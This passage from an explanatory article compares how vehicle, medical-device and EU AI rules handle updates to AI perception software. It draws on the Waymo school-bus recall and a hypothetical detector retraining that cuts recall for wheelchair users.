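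The manufacturer needs a system for managing updates, and the authority audits it. Before each update, the manufacturer must assess whether the update affects the vehicle's safety or any of its type-approved systems. If the update affects an approval, the manufacturer notifies the authority, which can extend the approval or ask for more tests. Otherwise, the manufacturer can release the update without asking the authority.

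Identification numbers link the software to its approvals. If the car doesn't store those numbers, the manufacturer must declare the software versions to the authority and update the declaration whenever the versions change, according to the text on Lexploria.

Regulation 156 controls how manufacturers manage updates. It doesn't cover how well a detector performs or mention recall on any slice. The nearest voluntary standard is ISO 24089, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from the Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority.

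A document summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, treats every retraining as a new version of the system. Developers must verify, validate and assess that version again, then release it under Regulation 156. Under this approach, even a small retraining requires these steps, but the company still has to decide which slices to test.

### UN rules on automated driving

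In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July, and it will take effect after six months, in late January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of them object. The EU already has approval rules for fully automated vehicles in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022).

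The new regulations rely more on a company's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on fixed tests with pass marks, as a co-chair of the drafting group explained in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach can cover any slice, including ones no regulator has thought of. But if a company leaves wheelchair users out of its safety case, there might be no separate test to reveal the omission.

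Officials are still working out how to apply the regulations, according to summaries of their documents on GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Britain has pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision. The Netherlands has proposed that authorities regulate how a company manages its data, validation and model changes, so they don't have to re-approve each model update. That would save a lot of work, but a company could follow a sound process and still have no test slice for wheelchair users.

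Japan has raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which one model handles everything from perception to driving decisions. Investigators may find it hard to reproduce such a system's failures or trace their causes. If the system doesn't output a list of detected pedestrians, developers can't calculate recall and would have to measure something like how often the car yields to wheelchair users.

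### A fix under investigation in the United States

No US federal regulator approves driving software before its release. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards. NHTSA can investigate suspected defects and press for a vehicle recall, meaning a formal repair campaign rather than the detection metric. NHTSA (2026) sought public comments on the draft global regulation to inform the US position. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases and monitoring after release.

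In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles because some had driven past stopped school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, traces the fault to software released on 20 August.

Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was still out.

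By Waymo's account, the cause was prediction, not perception. As with Tesla's version 10.3, testing the detector on stored images would not have revealed the problem. It was still a regression on one kind of situation, and it appeared when a change to one part of the software changed how an existing feature behaved.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October. Waymo installed a fix on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November and decided on 2 December to conduct a recall. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

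Eleven months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. NHTSA has not announced a conclusion.

The published counts don't establish how well the new software performs. Claims Journal reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. But *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email NHTSA sent to Waymo a week after the fix was complete, already mentioned 19 incidents in Austin. Most of those 19 probably involved the old software, so they are little use for judging the new version.

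Perception may have played a part in a later incident. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, the car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The car may have sent the question because its perception system had low confidence in what it detected, or as a routine check. The investigators have not yet determined the cause.

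*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. At the previous autumn's rate of 12 in about seven weeks, it would have received roughly 35 in the five or so months of school since then. This is encouraging, but the improvement may be due to later software rather than the November fix. Austin's school district had also asked Waymo to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school, and fewer encounters with buses would mean fewer citations. A fair comparison needs violations per encounter with a stopped bus, before and after the fix.

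### Advance approval in medical imaging

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise most medical devices with AI before they go on sale. Manufacturers ordinarily need a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. However, a predetermined change control plan lets them make changes that the FDA has approved in advance, according to *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a guide by the law firm Foley.

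The FDA first issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI in December 2024 and published a newer version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. The newer version also covers when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its approved plan may need a new authorisation.

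According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan describes the intended changes, how they will be developed, validated and installed, and their likely impact. For example, the makers of the network that finds collapsed lungs might plan to retrain it on images from new X-ray machines. The description would name the machines and the expected improvement. The methods would cover where the new images come from, how engineers retrain the network, which tests it must pass and how hospitals receive the update. The impact assessment would weigh the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

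The guidance recommends that manufacturers use test data that represent the device's intended patients and consider whether a change could introduce bias. It doesn't provide a complete list of subgroups. A breakdown by age and sex could easily miss the lung network's weakness on patients without a chest drain, so the manufacturer or an FDA reviewer would have to know about that subgroup and put it in the plan.

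If an update fails its tests, the manufacturer should record the failure and not install the update. The manufacturer can then look for the cause and try again, preferably on fresh test data.

### Substantial modification in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, "high-risk" systems must pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market and a new one after any substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

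For systems that continue to learn after they go on the market, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. It is less clear whether this exception covers a detector that developers retrain offline, because the detector doesn't learn in use. But the definition of a substantial modification also excludes planned changes, so the result may be the same.

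Regulators have not yet clarified what counts as a substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that the European Commission's AI Office is preparing guidelines on this. The Commission's separate *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover which systems are high-risk.

The EU AI Act has little direct effect on a pedestrian detector in a type-approved car, because most of its high-risk duties don't apply to such vehicles. The Commission must still take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new type-approval rules. The Act could apply in full to a similar detector in a roadside camera that holds traffic lights while people cross, because its high-risk list includes safety components used to manage road traffic. The camera's provider would have to document accuracy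 for the groups of people the system is meant to be used on, and could carry out the conformity assessment itself.

An amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed these duties. Systems that are high-risk because of their use, as the roadside camera would be, must comply from 2 December 2027. High-risk systems in products covered by EU safety law have until 2 August 2028, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

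Systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*. This exemption could discourage repairs. The provider of an old roadside detector that is weak at night might leave it unfixed for fear that a major redesign would end the exemption.

### The invented update under each regime

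In the hypothetical example, the night repair raised average recall but left recall for wheelchair users at 78%, below the 80% that the old safety case required. The table shows how each regime might treat this repair. The FDA row is for a hypothetical case in which a pedestrian detector has a plan of the same kind, and the AI Act row is for one in which the detector is in a roadside camera.

| Regime | Legal status | Who decides | Subgroups | Likely result |
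|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | The company | Company chooses | Reject if the company enforces its 80% requirement |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | The company, with an independent assessor | Prompts about vulnerable road users | Reject unless the company can justify a lower requirement |
| UN Regulation 156 | Binding where countries apply it | The company, and the authority if an approval is affected | None | Release possible if the update is properly assessed and recorded |
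| UN Regulation 185 | Not yet in force | The authority, relying heavily on the safety case | Mainly through the safety case | Reject if the safety case includes the 80% requirement |
| US federal vehicle law | Binding | The company | None specified | Release possible, with a risk of a later vehicle recall |
| FDA-style plan | Binding once authorised | The regulator approves the plan and the company applies it | Those in the plan | Reject if the plan has a minimum for wheelchair users |
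| EU AI Act | Duties start in December 2027 | The provider | Accuracy for relevant groups | New assessment if the loss was unplanned and affects compliance |

The same update could therefore be legal to release in the United States yet fail an FDA-style plan. But the plan would stop it only if it set a separate requirement for wheelchair users. If the plan required only that average recall not fall, the company could install the update without further review.

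### Approve a range of changes, or review each one?

The main argument for advance approval is speed. Waymo fixed its cars within weeks of finding the fault. The FDA's target for a common type of device review is 90 days, and at that autumn's rate, waiting that long would have meant about 20 more citations. Slow reviews also encourage companies to release changes in batches, which makes it harder to tell which change caused a regression.

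Advance approval also makes the company commit to its slices and margins before it sees any results. A company that has spent months on a retrained model will be tempted to explain away a loss on a small slice, which is harder to do if the regulator already has the pass criteria on file.

The case for reviewing each change is that a plan can describe the new night images and the expected gain at night, but not the side effects. An outside reviewer who sees the results may notice a loss that the plan didn't mention, and has less reason than the developers to overlook it. The regulator also gets a chance to spot small losses that build up over several updates.

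Without a test in which the car must stay stopped for a school bus, either approach could easily have missed the fault in Waymo's August release. A plan that allowed improvements in predicting other road users would probably have covered the release, and a reviewer might have seen nothing in its description to suggest a problem with school buses. Either approach could have caught the fault if it had required that test.

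Advance approval is better for frequent retraining if the plan lists the slices, sets a margin for each, and measures losses against both a fixed reference version and the latest one. The company should also have to send the regulator every slice result, including those from failed updates. A change that adds a new use, such as driving on unlit roads, or causes a loss outside the plan's limits should go back for individual review.
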